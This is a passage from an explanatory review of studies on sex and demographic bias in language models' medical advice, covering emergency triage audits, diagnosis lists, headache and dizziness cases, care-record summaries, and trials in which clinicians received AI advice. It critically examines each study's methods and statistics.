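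*Gender Bias in AI's Perception of Cardiovascular Risk* examined how psychiatric illness affects GPT-4's judgment of coronary risk in men and women. The researchers paired older women with younger men so that both had nearly the same probability of coronary disease, then asked GPT-4 which of the two was at higher risk. In the five pairs without psychiatric illness, GPT-4 always chose the woman, citing her age. With a condition such as anxiety disorder or schizophrenia added, it chose the man in 14 of 25 pairs.

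The 14 to 11 split is about what one would expect from unbiased choices between two equal risks. The evidence of bias is the shift from five out of five, since a psychiatric diagnosis gives no reason to think that the man's heart is at greater risk than the woman's. This evidence is weak because the first group had only five pairs and GPT-4 answered each question once. The diagnosis may have made GPT-4 discount the woman's symptoms, or it may only have made its answers less consistent.

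### EQUITRIAGE: 9,346 emergency cases in two versions

*EQUITRIAGE*, the audit by Young and Matthews, used far more cases, drawn from records of the same Boston emergency department that Coggan and colleagues studied. Each case became a short text with a first name, age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, pain level and medicines. The records contain no names, so Young and Matthews invented ones that matched the patient's sex and race. A second version of each text changed only the sex and the first name. In one pair, Keisha and DeShawn were both 59, with abdominal pain, rapid breathing and a pain score of 8.

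Young and Matthews excluded 22 cases that only one sex could have, such as prostate complaints, which left 9,346 pairs. They asked five LLMs to act as an experienced triage nurse and assign an Emergency Severity Index level. They set the temperature to 0, which should keep a model's answers consistent.

The first two columns of figures below are from the audit, as are the ratios by age. The net gap follows from the flip rate F and the directional ratio r:

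$$\text{net gap} = F \cdot \frac{r-1}{r+1}$$

The measure is the percentage of pairs in which the model rated the woman's case as less urgent, minus the percentage in which it rated the man's case as less urgent.

| Model | Flip rate | Directional ratio | Net gap | Ratio, age 18–44 | Ratio, age 45–64 | Ratio, age 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 | 1.87 | 2.90 | 1.97 |
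| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 | 0.91 | 1.66 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.68 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 0.89 |

DeepSeek and Gemini put women at a clear disadvantage. For GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral, the difference between men and women could be due to chance. Nemotron's ratio is also close to 1, but its answers changed so often that this ratio corresponds to a net gap against men about as large as Gemini's against women. The confidence interval for that gap is wide, from about 0.4 to 3 points.

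Young and Matthews describe the bias they found as substantially larger than the 2.1% reported for the AI copy of the Bordeaux nurses, but they are comparing ratios with a percentage. Measured as a net gap, the Bordeaux bias was about 1.1 points, close to Gemini's, and only DeepSeek's was much larger.

### How many of the flips are noise

To measure how often Gemini's ratings change when the case does not, Young and Matthews submitted 500 cases to it twice. Two of the 499 usable pairs (0.4%) got different ratings. With only two changes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%, still far below Gemini's flip rate of 11.7%. They did not repeat this test for the other four models.

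In another part of the audit, Young and Matthews tested a possible remedy by removing the name, age and sex from every case and replacing "he" and "she" with "they". The two versions of each pair then contained the same text, so any remaining change in rating was noise. Gemini's rating still changed in 0.5% of pairs, GPT-4.1-Nano's in 4.8%, DeepSeek's in 11.9%, Mistral's in 13.5% and Nemotron's in 63.5%.

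DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron change their ratings about as often, or more often, when the text is unchanged as when the patient's sex is changed, so their flip rates are no evidence that they respond to sex. This undermines the audit's conclusion that all five models were systematically sensitive to gender beyond random variation.

This objection does not explain DeepSeek's directional ratio. The model is erratic, but its errors also tend to put women at a disadvantage. The ratio was exactly 1.00 with the identical texts, as one would expect from random changes, and 2.15 (confidence interval 1.90 to 2.44) when the texts stated the patient's sex and name.

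### Swapping only the first name

Young and Matthews also tried to separate the effect of the name from that of the stated sex. When they replaced only the first name with another of the same sex and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, 18.5% of Gemini's ratings changed. When they changed only the stated sex, 19.2% changed. Oddly, both figures are higher than the 11.7% for changing the two together. Young and Matthews suggest that Gemini's ratings are more stable when the name matches the stated sex.

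That cannot explain the result for names alone, because Keisha and Aaliyah both match "female". A more likely cause is a change in the provider that ran the model. The main test used one provider and the later tests used another. The later tests produced just enough new answers for one run of each altered case, so the team seems to have compared altered cases from the second provider with original cases from the first. If the two providers ran Gemini slightly differently, many ratings would change regardless of the name. A third test supports this explanation. It removed the name and sex but kept the age, and it changed 18.0% of the ratings, almost the same as the other two. The 0.4% noise floor does not count against this explanation, because both runs of the noise test used the second provider.

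The 18.5% therefore provides little evidence about names. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret Gemini's directional ratio of 1.00 when only the sex was changed. Taken at face value, that ratio would mean that the word "female" alone did not disadvantage women.

DeepSeek's results are easier to interpret because the team used one provider throughout. Changing only the name gave a ratio of 1.02, changing only the stated sex gave 1.57, and changing both gave 2.15. DeepSeek rated women as less urgent because the text said they were female, and a woman's name seems to have strengthened the effect.

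### Chest pain and age

Chest pain produced the strongest skew in both DeepSeek and Gemini. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10, a ratio of 9.10. Gemini's ratio was 4.83. Young and Matthews do not say how many pairs involved chest pain, but they sampled evenly from eight kinds of complaint where they could, and an even split would give about 1,170. On that estimate, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 8% of the chest pain pairs and the man in less than 1%.

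The chest pain ratio is imprecise because one side has only 10 cases. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 17, though even the low end would be a strong skew. Chest pain does not account for all of DeepSeek's bias, since removing the chest pain pairs would lower its overall ratio only from 2.15 to about 1.95. The next highest ratios were 3.88 for neurological complaints and 2.41 for abdominal pain. The ratio was 1.45 for psychiatric complaints, where Young and Matthews had also expected a large gap. The skew against women appeared in every racial group, from 1.92 among Black patients to 2.79 among Hispanic patients.

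It is unclear from the ratio which rating was right, and a model might have overestimated the man's urgency. But a woman's lower average risk does not justify making her wait longer when she has new chest pain.

For Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano, the ratio rose steadily with age, and for DeepSeek it was highest between 45 and 64. Young and Matthews call this the reverse of the human pattern, citing Vaccarino's finding that the gap in deaths after a heart attack is widest among young women. The filmed patients in three countries are a closer comparison to triage ratings than deaths are, and there, too, the gap was wider at 55 than at 75.

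Men's excess risk of coronary disease shrinks with age, so a model that relied on true frequencies, as in Babylon's kind of defence, should treat men and women more alike in old age. Gemini treated them less alike. Young and Matthews suggest that models may more readily attribute an older woman's symptoms to something harmless, such as muscle pain or anxiety, but they did not test this. The age figures combine all complaints, so they don't show whether the skew in chest pain grew with age.

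### How a skewed model can still be calibrated

DeepSeek had the strongest skew against women and, together with Gemini, the best calibration between the sexes. To check calibration, Young and Matthews compared each rating with whether the hospital admitted the patient, counting transfers and deaths as admissions. Among patients DeepSeek rated 2, the hospital had admitted 58% of the women and 57% of the men, and among those it rated 3, the hospital had admitted 43% of both. The difference was at most 1.3 percentage points at every level.

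In an invented example, a model rates 1,000 women at level 2, of whom the hospital admits 580, and 1,000 at level 3, of whom it admits 430. A bias then moves 40 borderline women from level 2 to level 3, and half of them need admission. The admission rate becomes 560 out of 960, or 58.3%, at level 2 and 450 out of 1,040, or 43.3%, at level 3. Both rates change by only 0.3 percentage points, yet 40 women now wait longer because of their sex. Calibration compares averages over large groups, and a bias that affects a few patients in each group barely changes those averages.

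The outcome may also be biased. Coggan and colleagues found that this hospital admitted men more often than women with similar complaints, vital signs and diagnoses. If doctors there admitted too few women, a model that rated women's cases as less urgent would match their decisions and appear well calibrated.

None of the five models is ready to triage patients of either sex. Gemini, the most accurate, matched the nurse's rating in 44.3% of cases, and the others did in 35% to 37%. All five gave far too few patients the most urgent rating, a 1. The nurses gave it to 16.8% of the patients in the sample, and Gemini gave it to 1.6%. Unlike a nurse, the models could not see the patient. Stronger models are available in late 2026 and may do better.

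### Anxiety in GPT-4o's lists of diagnoses

A list of possible diagnoses can show whether a model has replaced a heart problem with anxiety, which a triage rating cannot. In the second half of their study, Krieger and colleagues took the notes of 50 consecutive patients with heart or blood vessel disease from the Boston hospital's records. They made a male and a female version of each note and asked GPT-4o 100 times per version for the ten most likely diagnoses, in order. They then checked where the patient's actual discharge diagnosis appeared in the list.

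GPT-4o's average ranking of the diagnosis differed significantly between the sexes for 11 of the 50 notes. It ranked the diagnosis lower for the woman in eight notes and lower for the man in three, all of which were about blood clots in the lung or leg. The largest difference was for a bulge in the abdominal aorta, which had an average position of 9.1 for the woman and 6.2 for the man. Some difference is reasonable there because the condition is several times as common in men. Other differences were too small to matter, such as 3.06 against 3.03 for coronary artery disease.

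Krieger and colleagues then looked for anxiety and panic disorder in the lists for these 11 notes. For four of the notes, GPT-4o ranked them higher for the woman. The table gives the average positions, where 1 is the top of the list. The lists had only ten places, so an average above 10 means the diagnosis was usually missing.

| Diagnosis at discharge | Its position, woman | Its position, man | Position of anxiety or panic, woman | Position of anxiety or panic, man |
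|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 1.3 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Atrial flutter | 10.6 | 8.9 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Heart muscle disease | 10.9 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| Heart attack without ST elevation | 10.9 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 10.4 |

Krieger and colleagues describe these as cases in which GPT-4o misdiagnosed women with anxiety instead of the heart condition. That overstates the result for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, where the correct diagnosis was almost always at the top for both sexes and anxiety was far below it. Atrial flutter, a related rhythm disorder, fits the description better, because GPT-4o usually left it off the woman's list and put anxiety in the middle. But it also ranked anxiety above flutter for the man, so describing the patient as a woman made an existing error worse. GPT-4o rarely gave the correct diagnosis for either version of the heart attack note.

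These differences are in the direction that diagnostic substitution would produce, and with 100 repetitions they are unlikely to be noise. But they are small and come from four notes at one hospital. The researchers also looked for anxiety only in notes where accuracy already differed, so the study does not show how often GPT-4o favours anxiety for women in general.

### A test that found almost no difference

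*Evaluation of Gender Bias in the Evaluation of Synthetic Cardiovascular Disease Cases* (2025) tested three small, openly available models: Gemma-2b, Phi and TinyLLaMA. The researchers created 500 synthetic patients aged 45 to 80 with chest discomfort and assigned their sex at random. Like the cardiologists in Daugherty's experiment, the models judged each case at the start and again after a stress test. They rated the likelihood of coronary disease, their certainty and the usefulness of further tests.

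Across 1,500 responses, the only significant difference was that Gemma-2b gave highly certain answers more often for women (58%) than for men (48%), and this was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers concluded that open models are largely neutral and may have advantages for fair care.

The study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 12.5 percentage points in a single model, or 7.2 with all three combined. Among Daugherty's cardiologists, the gap in how many rated angiography highly useful was about 10 points, so the study could have missed the same bias in a single model. Models this small may also be neutral because they make little use of the details of a case. The three models disagreed widely about how certain to be and which tests to recommend for the same patients. A model isn't neutral just because it is published.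 DeepSeek-V3.1 is also free to download, and it had the strongest skew against women in *EQUITRIAGE*.

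## Tests of AI advice: headache, dizziness, emergency cases and care records

Many people associate chest pain with men. Other complaints, such as headache with blurred vision, have a possible diagnosis that doctors associate with women, and a model can too readily use that diagnosis to explain a woman's symptoms. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) used this complaint to test for diagnostic substitution.

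### One headache at 25, 38 and 65

Wong wrote a single message in a patient's words, describing two weeks of constant headache that painkillers did not relieve, blurred vision, nausea on most mornings and spots before the eyes. These symptoms can mean that the pressure inside the skull is too high, which needs urgent investigation whatever the cause. In six versions of the message, a closing sentence gave the patient's age as 25, 38 or 65 and called the patient a man or a woman. A seventh version gave the age as 38 and left out the sex.

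Three models answered each version 30 times, for a total of 630 answers. Wong chose Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini because developers of symptom checkers are likely to prefer cheap, fast models. Each answer had to include a diagnosis, a severity score out of 10 and a recommendation of the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care. The table shows how often each model recommended the emergency room.

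| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

For 25-year-old patients, Claude recommended the emergency room in 29 of 30 runs for the man and 2 of 30 for the woman. Gemini seldom recommended it for anyone under 65, and never for a young woman. At age 38, Claude no longer showed a gap between the man and the woman. GPT-5.4-mini's gap had narrowed to 20 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance with only 30 runs for each patient. At 65, no model's advice differed between the man and the woman.

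The severity scores varied little, with every average between 7 and 9, so the models rated the young woman's symptoms as serious but still recommended an ordinary appointment.

### How the diagnosis lowers the urgency

Idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) is raised pressure around the brain without a tumour, clot or other visible cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men, and most of the women are of childbearing age, so it is reasonable for a model to consider it for a woman of 25. Doctors usually manage IIH in outpatient clinics. Wong argues that the models recommended an appointment for the young woman because they favoured IIH, and the emergency room for the man because they gave more weight to a tumour or other mass.

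The answers for 25-year-olds fit this account only in part:

| Model | Patient | Named IIH | Mentioned a mass | Chose the emergency room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Woman | 100% | 87% | 0% |
| Gemini | Man | 77% | 97% | 23% |
| Claude | Woman | 100% | Not reported | 7% |
| Claude | Man | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Woman | 67% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Man | 53% | 33% | 67% |

Gemini's answers fit this explanation best, because it named IIH for every woman of 25 or 38 but for only 27% of the men of 38. Claude named IIH for every 25-year-old of either sex and still sent nearly all the men to the emergency room. At 38, it named IIH for 87% of the women and sent all of them to the emergency room. Naming IIH therefore doesn't by itself make the advice less urgent. Mentioning a mass doesn't reliably go with an emergency referral either. Gemini mentioned one in most of its answers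 for young women and sent none of them, while GPT-5.4-mini sent 20 men and mentioned a mass for only 10.

The combination of youth, female sex and IIH seems to make the models treat the case as one for a clinic. The answer format may have contributed. Wong's prompt listed the diagnosis first, then the action, then the reasoning. An LLM writes its answer in order, so the diagnosis can influence the action. Asking for the action alone would test this, as would giving the model the diagnosis and changing only the patient's sex.

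Wong takes the agreement at 65 as proof that the models were relying on how common IIH is, because the disease is rare at that age. Gemini did stop naming IIH for 65-year-olds. But the models sent 90% to 100% of 65-year-olds to the emergency room, so their advice for men and women could hardly have differed, whatever the cause.

### Whether the lower urgency is defensible

Because women are more likely to have IIH, a tumour is a less likely explanation for a woman's symptoms than for a man's. But IIH can cause permanent blindness, and a doctor can diagnose it only after a brain scan has ruled out other causes. One of those causes, a clot in the veins that drain the brain, is also more common in young women. The woman is therefore at least as likely as the man to have something that needs prompt care. The models made the same mistake as a doctor who sends a woman home because panic is the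 most likely cause of her chest pain.

Wong lists several limits. The study used one complaint. No clinicians judged the same message, so the study cannot show whether the man's rate or the woman's was closer to correct. Many of the answers that sent a woman to an appointment also called for "urgent evaluation" or similar, so the percentages overstate the difference in advice. The models also had to answer at once, without asking about weight or medicines. Both affect the chance of IIH, so knowing them would have given the models less reason to rely on sex.

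The 30 runs also all used the same text, so, like the early tests of ChatGPT, they cannot show how often a model behaves this way in other cases.

### Emergency cases with identity labels

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, tested nine models on a much wider range of cases. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 emergency cases, and two physicians checked 200 of them. Each case appeared once without a label describing the patient and 23 times with one, such as "Black", "unhoused", "high-income" or "transgender woman". The models decided whether the case was urgent, what tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to recommend a mental health assessment. This preprint covers 432,000 answers. The version published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025 covers 1,000 cases and more than 1.7 million answers,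 according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

Across the nine models combined, Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients were more likely to get an urgent rating, but the increase was small, at 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models recommended advanced tests more often for high-income patients and less often for low-income ones. Patients described simply as men or as women were not among the groups with significant shifts. UCSF lists gender among the characteristics that changed the advice, but the gender differences in the preprint's combined results concern transgender patients. The study is therefore weak evidence that chatbots take women less seriously than men.

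The evidence is stronger for transgender patients. The models were more likely to rate them as urgent, to admit them to hospital and, above all, to recommend a mental health assessment. Omar and colleagues report that the models recommended this assessment about 32% more often for lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender patients than for heterosexual or unlabelled patients. One case described a 70-year-old with high blood pressure and severe chest pain that spread to the back, a typical sign of a tear in the aorta. Most of the nine models did not recommend a mental health assessment when the patient was unlabelled, but at least five did when the patient was labelled "transgender man", "transgender woman" or "non-binary". Two physicians found no medical reason for the assessment in such cases.

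The models may be responding partly to the label itself. In four of the preprint's five example cases, the label "heterosexual" also led most of the models to recommend an assessment. A model may treat any mention of sexuality in a note about back pain as relevant. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a paper on trustworthy use of medical AI, gives the published gap for these groups as six to seven times rather than 32%. Extra cases cannot explain such a large change, so the two figures probably use different baselines.

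Omar's team did not repeat cases to measure chance variation. This matters little for the large gap in mental health advice, but it could affect the preprint's overall "bias scores". These average the size of each group's difference from the unlabelled cases, ignoring direction, so random variation tends to raise them. The urgency scores were between 0.7% and 2.3%, and part of that may be noise.

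### Dizziness

Dizziness usually comes from a harmless inner-ear problem but is occasionally a sign of stroke, and the American study of missed strokes found that women were more likely to be sent home with a harmless explanation. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 emergency cases of dizziness, each written in a neutral form and with 33 different descriptions of the patient. It repeated every question ten times, producing 2.04 million answers, enough to separate the effect of a description from chance.

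Tessler and colleagues found that models were less likely to suggest a mental health referral for Black transgender women. In Omar's preprint, models suggested these referrals more often for transgender patients. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Tessler's label combines race with gender identity and Omar's does not. Still, correcting for too many mental health referrals could worsen the advice given to some of the patients the correction was meant to help.

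### Triage ratings that favour women

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, reports that 15 of 16 studies of gender found some bias. Wong cites this as more than 90% of models, but it is a share of studies, and a study that makes dozens of comparisons will often find at least one difference. The figure also doesn't distinguish bias against women from bias against men, and some models put men at a disadvantage.

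In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (2025), Lee, Shang and colleagues took a small public sample of the Boston emergency records and made a version of each case for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Seven models then assigned each version an Emergency Severity Index level, where a lower number means more urgent.

| Model | Average level, men | Average level, women | Significant difference |
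|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2.95 | 2.68 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.59 | 2.44 | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.76 | 2.65 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.02 | 3.06 | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.86 | 2.87 | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.48 | 2.49 | No |
| o3-mini | 2.87 | 2.87 | No |

Three models rated women as more urgent than men, and the other four showed no significant gap. The largest difference, for Claude 3 Sonnet, was about a quarter of a level. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed the gap for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini but not for Claude 3 Haiku.

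Race and sex together had a larger effect. For the same cases, GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average of 2.38 and white men 3.05. The researchers ran 11 tests, some with step-by-step reasoning and some without. White men came last in three, tied for last in one and never came first. These results do not support Lee and colleagues' claim that white men were the least prioritised group across all models.

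Lee's team suggest that the preference for women and some minorities comes from the later stage of training, in which developers steer a model away from harmful answers. This is plausible, since hospital records tend to show the opposite pattern, but the team did not test it. Young and Matthews used records from the same hospital and found that DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash rated women as less urgent. They changed the first name together with the sex and tested different models from Lee's team, so the two audits do not contradict each other, and a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

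Other tests found the same pattern as in clinicians. In the comparison of Chinese models in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), an analysis of gender-swapped emergency records from two countries, found a shift of about 1.1% towards less urgent ratings for women, which matches the corrected figure for Bordeaux. The researchers estimate that this shift would mean about 110,000 less urgent ratings a year for women in France, but warn that this is not a count of harmed patients. They call the shift very small and attribute its statistical significance largely to the sample size.

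### Physicians and models on the same rewritten cases

Few tests of AI systems include human clinicians, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is more biased than the people it would advise. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues asked ten physicians and five models whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. The cases included patients' posts on Reddit, messages from people with cancer and exam questions. GPT-4o rewrote each case with the patient's sex swapped, and again with every sign of sex removed. An answer counted as correct if at least two of three physicians had given it for the original version.

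Physicians' accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points when the patient's sex was changed or removed. The true effect is probably smaller, because each physician who judged an original case had helped to define its right answer. Averaged over the three questions and both kinds of rewriting, accuracy fell by 2.2 points for Llama, 3.3 for MedGemma, 3.4 for GPT-4o, 10.4 for Qwen and 15.0 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The gap between models and physicians remained when Gourabathina and colleagues kept only the cases in which most physicians gave the same advice before and after the change.

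These results are good evidence that models are less stable than physicians, but poor evidence of a bias against women. The main results combine men rewritten as women with women rewritten as men, so they do not show whether the models did worse on men or on women. Swapping the patient's sex also had almost the same effect as removing it. DeepSeek's accuracy on whether the patient needed a visit fell from 82.8% to 59.6% after a swap and to 59.5% after removal. The rewriting itself may have lowered accuracy, and, as in the Bordeaux study, there was no control rewrite that kept the patient's sex the same.

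The models recommended unnecessary care more often than they gave false reassurance. Most of them also recommended unnecessary visits and tests more often than the physicians did.

### Lists of diagnoses without a noise floor

In the third experiment of the Oxford study, Tsintsiper and colleagues reused the 50 cases that had been used for guessing the patient's sex. They gave each case to four models twice, once with a male patient and once with a female patient, and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. At a temperature of 0.5, the two lists contained different diagnoses in 58% of cases for both DeepSeek and Gemini, 66% for Claude and 78% for GPT-4o mini.

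These figures have no baseline for random variation, because the team never compared two lists for the same patient with the sex unchanged. They ran each version ten times and merged the ten answers into one list by ranking the diagnoses. If two diagnoses are about equally likely to take fifth place, two such lists for the same patient would differ about half the time, even if sex had no effect.

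The typical difference was also small. The researchers measured overlap as the number of shared diagnoses divided by the number of distinct diagnoses in the two lists. If one of the five diagnoses differs, the overlap is

$$\frac{4}{6} \approx 0.67$$

Average overlap at this temperature was between 0.66 and 0.78, so the lists usually differed by about one diagnosis or less. GPT-4o mini's overlap fell from 0.76 at a temperature of 0.2 to 0.50 at 1.0. Random variation rises with temperature, so much of the difference between its lists for men and women at higher temperatures is probably noise. DeepSeek's overlap fell only from 0.75 to 0.70, so its difference is harder to explain by noise alone. The team could test this with their existing data by splitting the ten answers for each sex into two halves and comparing the halves.

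### Giving the model a gender

A developer may present a medical chatbot as a female or male doctor. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, tested whether this changes its advice. They gave six models 117 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz, with the pictures described in words, and told each model that it was female, male or neither.

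The diagnoses hardly changed. In 91% to 97% of cases, a model was right under all three descriptions or wrong under all three. This measure can overstate consistency, because it counts three different wrong answers as consistent. The models were less consistent when asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer under all three descriptions in more than 90% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 81% and Llama 3.1 8B in 59%. Llama was more likely to call the patient's gender relevant when it played a man.

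Some of these differences are likely to be noise. In cardiology, Llama called gender relevant in 30.8% of cases when answering as a man and 23.1% when answering as a woman, which would be 4 cases and 3 if there were 13. It also sometimes called gender necessary for a diagnosis more often than it called it relevant, which is contradictory. Liu and colleagues ran each prompt three times but do not report how often a model's answers varied under the same description. They warn that a "male" model might attribute a woman's chest pain to stress where a "female" one would order tests, but this example is hypothetical.

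### Summaries of care records

Advice can also go wrong earlier, when a model summarises a patient's record. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this at the London School of Economics with real notes on 617 older people, with an average age of 82, who had applied to a London council for care. Rickman used Llama 3 to write a gender-swapped version of each note, excluding notes that would not make sense for the other sex. Llama 3, Google's Gemma and two models from 2019 then summarised both versions at six lengths.

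Llama 3 showed no significant difference between women and men on any measure. Gemma did, although every pair of notes described the same needs:

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |

Overall, summaries for men and women differed by under 5% in their use of physical health terms and by about 8% for mental health terms. Individual summaries show why the gap could matter. Gemma wrote that one man had gone to hospital after a fall and received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. In the woman's version, these became "subsequent health complications". Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, but described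 a woman with the same notes as independent "despite her limitations".

Rickman checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for the men, but in about 1.6 million checks for medical terms across all four models, only 18 terms appeared in a summary but not in the notes. The difference therefore came from Gemma leaving out women's problems. Gemma also opened women's summaries with phrases such as "The text describes" far more often than men's, and in a summary with a length limit, such phrases may take up space needed for a diagnosis.

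Gemma's summaries of men were more negative in tone than its summaries of women. A test of tone alone would count this as bias against men, but a more negative description can bring more help in a care system that allocates help according to need. Rickman did not measure whether social workers who read the summaries would offer women less care. Social workers would normally also meet the person, which should correct some of the error, but the summary may determine how soon they meet.

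## Trials and deployments: what happens when people act on AI advice

Mistaken AI advice harms a patient only if someone acts on it, as when a woman having a heart attack follows a chatbot's reassurance or a nurse accepts a triage program's low urgency rating for her. Researchers have tested how readily people follow such advice. Most of these tests used invented patients, and a few took place in working hospitals.

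### Physicians before and after GPT-4's advice

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 US physicians a film of a patient with a possible heart problem. They randomly assigned half to see a white man and half to see a Black woman, with both patients reading the same script. The patient had felt tired and slightly short of breath after a walk, and the patient's father had had a heart attack in his early sixties. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After each answer, they got advice from GPT-4 and could change their answer.

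| Share of answers that were correct | White man | Black woman |
|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4's advice | 47% | 63% |
| After GPT-4's advice | 65% | 80% |

Both groups of physicians improved by 18 percentage points, and Goh and colleagues conclude that the advice did not introduce or worsen bias. But for the first two questions, every physician read the same GPT-4 answer, which the team had prepared in advance. That advice could not favor either patient, so the experiment mostly shows that impartial advice helps both groups about equally, not how physicians would respond to biased advice. With 25 physicians in each group, it could also have missed a moderate difference in improvement. Because the patients differed in both sex and race, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

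Before receiving the AI advice, the physicians did better with the Black woman, the opposite of what an earlier study using the same films found. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching. The advice improved the physicians' decisions but barely narrowed the gap between patients, from 16 points to 15.

Most of the physicians underestimated the danger at first. Only 12% chose the correct answer on urgency, which was to give full-dose aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week. Much of the improvement came from this question. GPT-4 had an advantage because it read a text description of the ECG abnormality, while the physicians had to notice it in an image. Its advice also changed over time, and by May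 2024 ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test for the same case.

### Advice that is wrong about one group of patients

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested biased AI advice on hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused sudden breathing failure in nine written cases. Some of the AI's predictions came from a sound model and others from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients over 80. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians also saw explanations, which marked the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on, and 231 did not.

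Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The sound model with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinicians' accuracy did not recover even though some explanations plainly showed that the model was relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

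These figures suggest how a tool can help on average while harming one group. Suppose a model is sound for 90% of patients and biased for the other 10%, and clinicians respond as they did in this experiment. Average accuracy rises by

$$0.9 \times 4.4 - 0.1 \times 9.1 \approx 3.1 \text{ points}$$

A hospital that checked only average accuracy would be pleased with the tool, even though accuracy for the smaller group had dropped by 9.1 points. If that group were younger women with chest pain, the hospital would notice the drop only by examining their results separately.

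The wording of advice can matter more than an explanation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose between medical help and the police. The team varied the man's race and whether the summary identified him as Muslim. It then used only 2,000 short example sentences to train a language model, GPT-2, to recommend the police more often for Black and Muslim men.

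Without AI advice, neither group of participants showed a significant bias. Some participants then received the biased model's advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others received only a flag for risk of violence.

| Clinicians' odds of calling the police | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men compared with white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
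| Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |

Only the biased instructions produced significant differences. The contrast between instructions and flags is less certain than it appears in the table, because each figure comes from about 80 to 100 clinicians. For Black men, the gap between 1.54 and 1.12 could be due to chance. How often clinicians followed the biased model at all is better evidence. An instruction to call the police nearly tripled their odds of doing so (2.82), while a flag had no detectable effect (0.87).

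Good advice also had less effect when it was given as a flag. Clinicians' odds of calling the police rose by a factor of 2.74 when an unbiased model instructed them to, but only 1.57 when it displayed a flag. A hospital that switches to flags to protect women from a biased triage program may therefore lose some of the benefit when the program is right. The men in crisis were all fictional, and the experiment did not vary sex, but clinicians who follow a biased instruction about race would probably follow one about women too.

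### Patients who use a chatbot alone

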